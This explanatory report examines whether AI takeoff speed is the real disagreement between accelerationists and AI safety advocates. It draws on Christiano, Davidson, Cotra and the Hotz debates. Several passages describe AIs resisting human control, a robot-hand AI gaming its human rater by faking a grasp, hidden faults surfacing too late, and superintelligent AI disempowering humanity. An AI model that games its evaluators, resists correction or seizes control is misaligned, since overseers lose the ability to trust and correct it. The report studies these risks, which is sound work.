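# Gradual or Sudden Takeoff: The Factual Disagreement Behind AI Accelerationism

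## What is takeoff speed, and who is arguing about it?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with roughly human ability to AI that far exceeds it and transforms the world. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Some forecasters expect it to take decades, others a few years, and a few have argued for weeks or even hours. Economists and AI theorists first argued about the question on blogs, but it has since become part of a louder dispute over policy. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as possible. AI safety advocates believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they want precautions or a slowdown.

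### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do. People disagree about how much "roughly all" must cover, and those with looser definitions can expect AGI sooner. Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2023 report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a demanding definition, under which AGI could perform practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional. It could be one system or many narrower ones working together. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

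A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It is separate from takeoff speed, although people often talk as if one settled the other. Someone who expects AGI in 2028, but thinks it will take another thirty years of building chip factories, running experiments and waiting for results before machines far surpass people, has a short timeline and expects a gradual takeoff. Someone who expects AGI no earlier than 2070, and superintelligence a month later, has a long timeline and expects a sudden takeoff. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but a gradual takeoff.

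### What "fast" can mean

Someone who predicts a fast takeoff may be talking about how long it lasts, whether progress comes in jumps, or whether the effects show up in the economy. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Many writers now call a three-year takeoff "slow", which confuses newcomers and has confused some participants in the debate. Others prefer "soft" and "hard"; the LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* page describes a soft takeoff as lasting years or decades. This report uses the plainer words "gradual" and "sudden". A gradual takeoff lasts years or decades, and weaker systems have large, visible effects before the most powerful ones exist. A sudden takeoff lasts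 days to months, with little warning from weaker systems.

Progress can be smooth and still very fast, so a prediction that AI progress will be continuous is much less reassuring than it sounds. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Because the growth rate is constant, anyone who later plotted the right quantity would see a smooth curve, even though people living through it would experience a sudden change. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of the lessons he drew from his report, Davidson gives about a 15% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year even if AI progress has no discontinuities.

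Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast its impact grows. He guesses that AI could go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in about three years. If the AI does what people intend, he expects businesses to take about ten years to hand over the work. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, workers whose jobs are at stake will resist, and people will hesitate to let machines make important decisions. He expects much shorter delays inside AI companies, where managers can put a new system to work on AI research straight away. Someone watching economic statistics and an engineer at an AI company could therefore honestly disagree about how fast AI was changing things in the same year.

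### Two ways to measure it

The best-known measure of takeoff speed comes from "Takeoff Speeds", a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows a little under 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, which would still involve growth far faster than today's.

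"Complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. Without that requirement, the test would always be met, because any year in which output doubles falls inside some four-year period in which output at least doubled.

AI Impacts, a group that looks for historical precedents, applied the same rule to the past in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). It searched estimates of world output for any doubling that came without an earlier one taking at most four times as long, and found two candidates. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. The records for those millennia are thin. All growth since then, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow. A sudden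 takeoff by Christiano's measure would be the first such break in about five thousand years, which is a reason to doubt it, though perhaps a modest one if AI is as unusual as both sides think.

Davidson measures takeoff speed by what AI could do rather than by economic output. His measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find the change profitable and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. "Cognitive" covers any part of a job that a person does with the brain or could do remotely, so it includes some of a plumber's work as well as an accountant's. The 20% starting point is admittedly arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, since a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% was too late,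 since AI might already be transforming the world by then. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, about half of which pays for labour.

To turn this into years, he estimated how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software quality) it would take to train the 100% system than the 20% one. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, with a plausible range from 10 times to 100 million times. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, crossing the gap takes about eight years. But AI that can do part of the research should speed it up, and a fuller model that includes this effect gave five years on his best-guess inputs. When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, the median fell to about three years. He gives a one in ten chance that takeoff lasts less than four months and a one in ten chance that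 it lasts more than twenty years.

Davidson measures the time leading up to AGI, while Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson guesses that the move from AGI to superintelligence will take less than a year, so his "three-year takeoff" is mostly a claim about what comes before AGI. His measure and Christiano's can also give different results for the same future. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity arrives before AI is adding even $3 trillion a year to the economy. In that case, AI's abilities may visibly improve for years while very little shows up in the output figures.

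### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

The dispute goes back to late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected an AI to reach a point at which it could keep improving itself, each improvement making the next one easier, until it was far beyond human ability, a process nicknamed "foom". Hanson thought it very unlikely that one project, starting small, could outgrow the rest of the world, because useful abilities come from many small innovations spread across an economy. In a live debate in 2011, printed with the blog posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he compared a mind to a city, saying that a better street plan helps but New York is productive mainly because of everything already in it. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same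 brain as humans and build no cities, and he guessed that researchers were about ten deep insights away from a thinking machine. Hanson himself had argued earlier in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that if machines reached human level and history repeated its pattern, the world economy might come to double every week to month. He also granted that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the danger. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years rather than a week.

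Christiano later took up the gradual side, arguing less from economic history than from how people build things. He reasoned that before anyone makes an extremely capable AI, someone will make a slightly worse one that will already have changed the world a good deal. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote objections to the 2018 essay as he read it, and the two then argued directly. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) records their disagreement about how much effect a precursor would have. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some earlier version, but denied that a version with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes, he argued, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower than the finished one, and chimpanzees did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways," he wrote. Christiano replied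 that evolution had never been selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies select for usefulness all the time and would be very unlikely to miss a large, easy gain. Yudkowsky also rejected economic output as the measure of takeoff, since regulators can keep a self-driving car off the road for years but could not do the same to a hostile superintelligence. Christiano considered a gradual takeoff likely but not certain, and according to Astral Codex Ten, he still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

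### Who is arguing now

Hanson, Christiano and Yudkowsky all expected AI to remake the world, but the policy debate involves more people. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is an online movement whose members believe the ethical course is to push technology forward as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google, started the AI hardware company Extropic, and posts as "Beff Jezos". In *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he wrote the movement's manifesto with a co-founder who goes by "bayeslord". Verdon was anonymous until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) reported that by then prominent investors such as Marc Andreessen had put "e/acc" on their profiles, and that the movement's main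 targets were "decels", people who want to slow AI down for safety reasons.

George Hotz is an American programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and later founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai. He is close to e/acc in outlook but does not speak for it, so his arguments are only indirect evidence about the movement. In 2023 he publicly debated two safety advocates, Connor Leahy and Yudkowsky. Leahy helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built openly available language models, and then co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and had by then spent about two decades warning that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

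One explanation of the dispute is that the two sides expect AI to advance at different speeds. On this account, accelerationists expect gradual progress, with time to notice and fix faults as they appear, while safety advocates expect a sudden jump that leaves few chances to get it right, perhaps only one. Both camps, on this view, want roughly the same things and would agree on policy if they agreed about speed.

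That makes takeoff speed what people in these debates call a crux, a question on which someone's conclusion depends. Two engineers might disagree about whether to close a cracked bridge. If one wants it open because she thinks the crack is stable, and the other wants it closed because he thinks the crack is growing, a few weeks of measurements should settle the matter. But if she wants it open because the town needs it, the measurements won't change her mind. For the explanation to hold, an accelerationist who came to expect a sudden takeoff would have to start wanting a slowdown, and a safety advocate who came to expect a gradual one would have to stop wanting one.

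## Why would takeoff speed decide whether to accelerate?

Takeoff speed matters to AI policy mainly because it limits how many times people can build an AI system, watch it fail, work out why and build a better one before AI becomes too powerful to correct. Engineers rarely get a complicated machine right the first time, so someone who expects dozens of chances and someone who expects one can both reason sensibly and want opposite policies.

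### The case for going faster

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the gradualist case in reply to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. They argue that cars, planes and electricity became safer because people used them, noticed problems and corrected later versions. They expect the same of AI unless it passes instantly from being too weak to resist control to being able to destroy humanity, and they think there will be a long stretch in between. They place Microsoft in that stretch already, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over the world. They think AIs in a similar position would sometimes resist control, and people would have time to notice and respond.

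In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett argues that AI would speed up medicine so much that, with a ten-year delay, nearly a billion people would die from illnesses and ageing that AI might have cured. He also thinks a delay would do little to make AI safer. He says planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe through large-scale use, and a halt would mostly interrupt that kind of learning. He would still accept some delays. A one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points seems clearly worthwhile to him, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point does not.

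One commenter pointed out that if people become safe by adapting to a technology as it spreads, speeding up the technology makes adapting harder. Barnett's argument therefore works only if AI develops slowly enough to leave plenty of time to adapt even after accelerationists have sped it up.

### The case for slowing down

Safety advocates can accept everything Barnett writes about planes. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, grants at the start of *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* that trial and error works well in most fields, and that humanity would probably survive if it worked for AI. He then looks for ways it could fail. The most familiar is a fast takeoff, in which the first system to make the jump in capability has to be right on the first try.

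Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it. Soares has compared this to launching a space probe, which may be impossible to repair after launch. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, ties a first critical try to the first moment, if there is one, when AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. If that moment will come within months of the first serious warning, slowing down looks like the only way to get a second chance.

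Some opponents of a slowdown accept this reasoning about speed. AI researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended) comes from fast takeoffs. In a gradual takeoff, each system is only a little more powerful than the last, so developers can use AIs they have tested to help check the new one. In a sudden takeoff, the new AI would be much smarter than its overseers and all the AIs they trust.

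Belrose nevertheless opposes a pause, because it could cause the jump that safety advocates fear. Most proposals for a pause would not restrict chip research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all of that computing power as soon as the pause ended. A stock of existing computing power that has not yet been used for advanced AI is called a compute overhang. Someone could therefore oppose a pause because they fear a sudden takeoff.

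### Counting the chances to fix a fault

A simple model illustrates how much depends on time, though its numbers are not estimates. Let T be the length of the dangerous but recoverable period, when AI can do serious harm but people can still correct it. Let c be the time it takes to notice a fault, find its cause, and develop and deploy a fix. Developers then get n = T/c attempts, rounded down. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

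Suppose a cycle takes 4 months and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. For a gradual takeoff, let T be 48 months, roughly how long Davidson expects it to take to get from AI that can do a fifth of human work to AI well beyond human ability, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. Developers get 12 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.8¹², or about 7%, so developers have about a 93% chance of fixing the fault. If T is 6 months, they complete one attempt and have a 20% chance.

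The number of correction cycles matters here, not months. If developers could find and fix a fault in two weeks, a six-month takeoff would allow 13 attempts and be about as safe as the 48-month one. If each correction took two years, the 48-month takeoff would allow only two attempts, and the chance of a fix would fall to 36%. Whether progress is smooth makes no difference, since smooth progress can still be very fast.

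The same arithmetic explains why the two sides value delay so differently. Adding a year to the 6-month takeoff raises the chance of a fix from 20% to 59%, while adding a year to the 48-month one raises it only from 93% to 96%. Barnett's terms are a year's delay for a ten-point cut in the risk of extinction. In the sudden case, a year achieves that cut if the fault, left unfixed, has more than about a 26% chance of killing everyone. In the gradual case, a year can never cut the risk by more than about three points, even if the fault is certain to be fatal. Barnett thinks the risk of extinction is very low, so he might refuse the delay in both cases, but speed alone can change the answer for someone less confident. The extra year must also fall inside the dangerous period, because a pause that ends before that period begins adds no attempts.

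All these figures rest on five assumptions:

- Faults show before they are fatal.
- The damage is reversible.
- Each attempt's chance of success is independent of the others.
- Lessons learned on weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.
- Someone acts on what people learn.

The first assumption matters most. If there is a 30% chance that the fault stays hidden until it is too late, attempts to fix it help only in the other 70% of cases. The chance of success then falls from 93% to about 65% in a gradual takeoff and from 20% to 14% in a sudden one, and extra time cannot raise it above 70%.

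Wentworth expects hidden faults because he thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI on people's ratings of its output, rewards whatever looks good to the rater. He compares it to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and soon gets software that fails silently. In one case, an AI controlling a robot hand learned to hold the hand in front of a ball so that the hand seemed to be grasping it. Other faults take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol ran well in engines, and only decades of large-scale use could have revealed the harm it did. Correcting faults that take decades to appear would take longer than most takeoffs, including gradual ones.

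Yudkowsky and Soares go further and compare AIs to hostile dragons that people try to enslave. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they write that it would hardly matter how fast the dragons grew, since once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." In the model, their view corresponds to a chance near 100% that the fault stays hidden, so takeoff speed makes almost no difference. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

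The assumption that attempts are independent is also generous. If developers have misunderstood a fault, their tenth attempt may fail for the same reason as their first. Suppose current methods can fix half of all faults, with a 40% chance per attempt, and can never fix the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 20% of the time, as before, but twelve attempts now succeed only about 50% of the time instead of 93%. Gradual takeoff then loses most of its advantage, which came from repeated attempts.

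Whether lessons carry over is disputed. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett argued that judging work is usually easier than doing it, so people could check an AI slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help align a smarter one, and repeat the process. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that by this logic GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. As he recalled the experiments, such a chain helped with chess puzzles but not with training a chatbot.

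The remaining assumptions depend partly on the kind of fault. For example, a company can withdraw a rude chatbot, but nobody can withdraw a virus once it is spreading. Someone also has to pay for the fix. AI companies say they will use their own AIs for safety work when the danger grows, but Rob Wiblin, introducing a conversation with Ajeya Cotra recorded in October 2025, noted that none had committed to a particular share of their AIs' work.

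### Cotra's yardstick

In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra argues that the disagreement over AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines", by which she means the time from AGI to a world that AI has transformed. A decade ago people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even people who doubt the risk often expect AGI within ten years or think it is already here.

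She measures it by progress in physical technology, since people mean such different things by "superintelligence". She supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress those fields will make in each calendar year after that, counting one year of progress as the average yearly pace of discovery over the past twenty years.

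On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Then, in weeks or even days, the AI produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. This is a problem for the correction model because most of the public would see little sign of trouble while correction was still possible.

In what Cotra calls the slow view, AI also improves AI, but the process speeds up only when machines can do the physical work as well, such as building chips and the factories that make them. People would see changes in the physical world before AI could fully replace scientists. Even so, the world would become unrecognisable within years.

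The third view is that there will be no takeoff. AI will speed up research modestly, or only keep it from slowing down, and a calendar year will bring roughly one year of progress. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk of extinction hold this view.

Cotra thinks several policy questions depend on takeoff speed. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons, the first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on the others. If AIs can easily invent a plague and then build computers that reproduce without human help, they could drive humanity extinct. She wants to slow down if doing so would give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before that of 2200 arrives. If a year of AI brings only about one year's worth of progress, these worries have little force.

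Cotra gave rough timelines for both camps in her interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The accelerationists she finds reasonable expect the world to take 50 or 100 years to absorb AI, and they want to cut red tape so that it takes 35. People worried about extinction expect the upheaval to take between a week and five years, and they want to stretch it to perhaps ten. Wiblin, the host, said the two sides might be aiming for much the same pace. Cotra thinks the time between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence beyond human control could be a year or less. If each attempt at a fix takes four months, a year allows three attempts and a 49% chance of success, or 34% if there is a 30% chance that the fault stays hidden.

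Her account of the sceptics comes from conversations rather than a survey, and it does not fit every accelerationist. Barnett wants AI sooner because he expects so much from it, including AI agents that replace human workers in many jobs and transform medicine.

### Who would do the safety work

Speed may also change how many people work on aligning AI. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI…* describes how much else its author had to rethink after coming to expect a slow takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when the essay appeared, so the people who already worry about extinction have to do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker commercial systems, and companies assign large teams to them because faulty products lose customers.

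This could widen the gap between the two takeoffs. More researchers and money might shorten the correction cycle or make each attempt more likely to succeed, so a gradual takeoff could bring both more attempts and better ones. Companies would also do much of the safety work out of self-interest, which strengthens the accelerationist's position.

Takeoff speed also changes what people worried about extinction need to do. In a fast takeoff they need to solve a technical problem, while in a slow one they need to guess which problems companies will neglect and work on those. The essay reports a shift toward the view that companies would try simple versions of many well-known safety proposals without prompting. One of these is debate, in which AIs argue against each other to help a human judge which is right. Companies that train AIs to answer questions will naturally ask their existing AIs to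 help check the answers.

In the comments on his essay, Wentworth made a similar point about faults that people can easily see. Customers complain about them, testers report them and engineers train them away, whether or not any safety researcher is involved. He concluded that safety researchers add little by working on such faults and should look for the ones nobody notices.

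## What did George Hotz tell Leahy and Yudkowsky about takeoff?

If takeoff speed divides the two camps, an accelerationist should respond when challenged that AI will develop slowly enough for people to fix it along the way. George Hotz told Yudkowsky almost exactly that in August 2023. But earlier that summer he gave Leahy different reasons, most of which would hold even if he were wrong about speed.

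### The debate with Leahy

Hotz and Leahy talked for about 90 minutes on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Hotz opened by saying that humans had changed little between 1980 and 2020, while computers had gone from the Apple II to the MacBook. He saw no reason for computers to stop improving once they reached the human level. He also did not expect a machine to become intelligent suddenly, because he thought intelligence was "all on a gradient".

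About 32 minutes into their conversation, Hotz asked Leahy whether he expected a hard takeoff. Leahy said he didn't know but couldn't rule it out. Hotz replied, "I can't see how that would possibly happen."

Leahy described one way AI ability could jump very quickly. There might be an undiscovered algorithm, not especially hard to find, with which human-level AI would need no more computing power than a mobile phone has. If an AI found it, the machines to run it would already exist.

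Hotz granted that something like this was possible but gave two reasons for doubting it. First, a discovery still has to be put into production, and running a company had taught him how long everything takes. Even with a recipe for the lead and copper superconductor they had been discussing, he said, people would need ten years to scale it up. Second, he thought the history of factoring algorithms (methods for splitting large numbers into primes) showed that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, so a million-fold or billion-fold gain from software alone would shock him.

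The argument for a ten-year delay works well for superconductors but poorly for Leahy's algorithm. Nobody can use a new material until someone builds a plant to make it, but anyone can copy a program onto computers that are already running. Developers would still have to train and test the new AI, but that would hardly take ten years. The second reason is stronger because it bears on whether such an algorithm exists.

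Leahy then said that a hard takeoff was "definitely not" his main scenario, though he added that the takeoff he expected might sound hard to Hotz. Like Yudkowsky, he pointed to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and he thought a modest increase in scale could likewise carry AI across a threshold. He called this a soft takeoff. Hotz said he agreed, and neither asked how many months or years it would take.

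Leahy therefore fits the speed explanation poorly. He thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely but still wanted strict limits on AI development, partly because he could not rule one out.

### How much computing power would frighten Hotz

Leahy had proposed a temporary cap on the computing power that a developer may use to train a single AI. At about 35 minutes, Hotz said he "kind of" agreed with the idea, which is more than most accelerationists would concede, but he objected to the level. He argued that a cap anywhere near GPT-3 or GPT-4 would block systems that at most match a few capable people. He wasn't worried about such systems, even supposing that some of them would be as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann.

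Hotz said things would get scary when someone could do "a humanity's training run" in 24 hours, meaning use as much computation in a day as human beings had used in two million years. Such a machine would work about 730 million times as fast as humanity did on average over that period. On his geohot blog later that summer, he estimated that all the world's machines had about one eighty-thousandth of the computing power of all living human brains. By his own figures, then, no developer was close to that threshold.

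Hotz was more nervous about how an AI learns. GPT-4 didn't scare him, because it learned from human writing, and he described it as repeating the internet "mushed around a little bit". He would be more scared of a system as good as GPT-4 that had taught itself from a few simple rules. He had in mind MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself. Leahy agreed that GPT-4 posed essentially no existential threat to humanity and that a MuZero-like system built on top of it would be a different matter.

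At about 37 minutes, either Hotz or Leahy said "let's stop". An automatic transcript attributes the words to Hotz, but it probably merged two speakers, because the turn begins with the end of a sentence Leahy had started. If Hotz did say it, he briefly agreed that some AI systems would justify halting development. Leahy took the exchange as agreement and said he would be happy to look for the right limit.

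Leahy gave two reasons for wanting a low limit on training compute. First, with all of humanity possibly at stake, he wanted a couple of years to understand how intelligence scales. Second, he thought today's methods might be wasting most of the computing power they use. He pointed out that someone from 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as a modern engineer but would build far worse weapons, because people had not yet worked out how to reason about cause and effect or run experiments. Leahy said a GPT-4-sized training run might be enough to produce an AI with a smaller "brain" than ours but much better habits of thought, though he did not say this was likely.

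### Hotz's other reasons against a pause

Less than four minutes after the talk of stopping, Hotz argued against any pause. He first objected that Leahy had treated the world without AI as safe. Hotz said nuclear weapons could destroy it "any minute", so waiting is also risky. He compared this to his driver-assistance business, where critics focus on one accident with the device and ignore the five that might have happened without it.

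The comparison works only if AI lowers the other risks. Late in the debate, Leahy argued that humanity would eventually invent some doomsday device and that AI would make this happen sooner. Hotz accepted both claims but still thought a pause would be worse than releasing AI to everybody. But if AI brings doomsday weapons sooner, the background danger is at least partly a reason to go slowly. Hotz never put numbers on either side of the comparison.

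His second reason was that a state might get control of AGI and become so powerful that nobody could compete with it. This was the existential risk that concerned him, rather than an AI "going rogue." He had opened by describing a chicken farmer, who rules thousands of chickens because he is smarter than they are. By that comparison, Hotz would be one of the chickens if officials restricted open-source AI and gave trusted people the computing power. At about 1 hour 14 minutes, Leahy suggested that people might cooperate to keep some lethal technology from being built. Hotz thought that would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny and I'd rather die."

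That answer doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Someone who would rather die than live under the enforcement a ban requires won't change his mind if he learns that takeoff will last six months.

Hotz offered to support only one rule, at about 1 hour 2 minutes, and it follows from the same fear. It would forbid any organisation from holding 51% of the world's computing power, and he thought the limit might be as low as 20%. Unlike Leahy's cap, which would slow the most advanced systems, Hotz's would let total computing power grow without limit, provided nobody owned too much of it.

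Hotz hopes that many people will have AIs of similar strength and will keep one another in check. In this argument, a gradual takeoff helps because nobody gets far ahead, not because it gives people time to correct mistakes. When Leahy asked what would happen if the two of them found a powerful new algorithm and posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub, Hotz expected mostly good things. He first denied that anyone would find an algorithm with a million-fold advantage. A tenfold one, he said, would not upset the balance of power, and keeping it secret would only bring federal agents to the door.

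Leahy showed how a tenfold gain might grow. If it brought AI to von Neumann's level on one small computer, the owner could buy a thousand of those computers, and the thousand von Neumanns could find further improvements of two to ten times. The combined advantage would be between 10,000 and 100,000 times. Each step is modest, but together they would put whoever took them first out of reach. Hotz did not dispute the arithmetic. They then discussed whether federal agents or a handful of people who want humanity dead would be more dangerous with such a machine. Hotz said the government was more likely to kill everyone and the online accelerationists more likely to kill most people.

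In the same answer he said he was not e/acc, though earlier he had called something like effective accelerationism one of two reasonable positions, the other being to abandon technology and live in the woods.

Leahy also said that if someone could show him how to make an AI that really cares about people, he would consider the problem solved and be ready to discuss accelerationism again. Hotz was more pessimistic and doubted that such a method was possible, but he wanted to go ahead anyway. He planned to treat his AI as an equal, be kind to it and hope for the best.

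### The debate with Yudkowsky

On 15 August 2023 Hotz debated Yudkowsky for 90 minutes on YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. This time he focused on the speed of takeoff. About four minutes in, he accepted that an AI could improve itself and that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. But he denied that intelligence could "go critical", like a nuclear reaction, entirely inside a server farm and then kill everybody with tiny diamond robots. He called that an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

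Yudkowsky replied at once that the danger didn't depend on that rate of progress, only on a large enough gap between AIs and people, however long it took to open. He asked how large the gap would have to be, and how fast it would have to open, for Hotz to expect disaster. Hotz instead asked when it would happen. Yudkowsky said he expected AGI within their lifetimes, but that dates and the order in which abilities arrive are much harder to predict than where the process ends.

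Hotz kept returning to timing for most of the first hour. At about 11 minutes Yudkowsky asked why it mattered, and Hotz said that timing tells you when to shut AI down. That answer is the best evidence in either debate that his position depended on speed, since it implies that he would want to stop at some point. Yudkowsky objected that nobody will know exactly when the dangerous system will arrive. A few minutes later Hotz said that the economy grows all the time, which is mostly good, and that the question is how fast is too fast. Yudkowsky replied that it depends on what is growing. He was happy for most things to grow quickly, but not weapons, viruses or computer chips.

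The longest exchange on takeoff came at around 40 minutes. Hotz said they seemed to agree that there would be no foom. Yudkowsky said he still disagreed but didn't consider it a crux, because AI could kill everyone without a foom. Hotz then gave the argument that the speed explanation attributes to accelerationists, that time matters because people can use it to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said that things would not go that slowly, and that he had seen the people working on the problem and they were not going to solve it.

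In the simple correction model, Yudkowsky's reply means that each attempt has almost no chance of success. If the chance is one in a thousand, twelve attempts succeed about 1% of the time and one attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, so a takeoff of four years is nearly as bad as one of six months. A takeoff of several centuries might be different. Hotz made a similar point when he said politicians would reasonably want to know whether superintelligence was one year, ten years or a thousand years away. Yudkowsky's indifference to foom depends on how much time would be enough, and the two men did not settle that question.

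At about 44 minutes, Hotz predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. When Yudkowsky asked how he knew, Hotz admitted that such predictions are hard and cited his 2015 prediction that there would be no self-driving cars within ten years. He thought it quite possible that in fifty years machines would surpass people at everything, including designing AI and manipulating people, but he denied that this would mean disaster.

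In his closing remarks, Hotz said he had come to argue against a foom lasting less than ten years and that Yudkowsky had set the idea aside. Yudkowsky repeated that he still disagreed about foom but did not think the dispute depended on it. His summary did not mention speed. He compared plans for surviving among superintelligent AIs to plans for perpetual motion machines, which fail for a simple reason however many gears the inventor adds. He argued that if none of the powerful AIs wants humans alive and free, no arrangement of them will keep humans that way.

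Viewers disagreed about whether Hotz was right to set foom aside. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, found Hotz's position hard to pin down and summarised his main argument as "We'll have time to adjust." Miessler thought Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because it would hardly matter whether superintelligence took one year or twenty-five if nobody was going to be ready. He still saw one hopeful possibility, that early disasters would attract wide attention. If somebody used an AI agent to hire drones for a killing, and dozens of copycat attacks followed within two days, governments would pass new laws almost at once. This argument about warning time holds only if the early failures come well before the fatal one.

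*Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, another viewer's response, agreed with Hotz that timing is important and said the debaters had hurried past a real disagreement about foom. It also faulted Hotz for reasoning that because nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, it must be decades off. Both complaints seem fair. Yudkowsky could fairly say that his conclusion didn't rest on foom, but Hotz's rested partly on foom not happening, so the question was still a crux for Hotz.

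### An economy that doubles every two years

Hotz published his own account of the debate the next day. He predicts that the rise of thinking machines will be "slow and predictable", like the rise of the machines that replaced muscle. Because machines multiply about ten times as fast as people and will gradually take over the work, he imagines that the economy will double every two years, compared with about every 23 years now. He writes that doubling every day would be scary, but that every two years "sounds awesome".

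An economy that doubles in two years grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each year. That is 41% annual growth, against 3% now. One year of it would add as much, in proportion, as almost twelve years of growth at today's rate:

| | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | 3% | 41% |
| Time to double | about 23 years | 2 years |
| Size after 10 years, starting from 1 | 1.3 | 32 |
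| Time to grow 32-fold | about 117 years | 10 years |

Few people would call that slow, since it would fit more than a century of ordinary growth into a decade. The accelerationists Cotra finds reasonable expect the world to change far more slowly.

His arithmetic also mixes two comparisons. He gets the tenfold figure by comparing the world's computing power, which he assumes will double every four years, with the human population, which at its fastest doubled in about 35. He then divides the economy's 23-year doubling time by the same ten. If the economy grew only as fast as computing power, it would double every four years. That is growth of 19% a year, the rate Christiano uses to mark a slow takeoff and more than six times the present rate.

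Hotz expects the world to reach a two-year doubling time slowly. By the same post's count of computing power, machines would need more than sixty years to match all human brains. Someone who believes that can consistently call the approach gradual and the eventual growth extremely fast. But Hotz says only that doubling in two years is fine and doubling in one day is frightening. He doesn't indicate where between the two he would start to worry, and Hanson's old estimate of a week to a month falls within that range.

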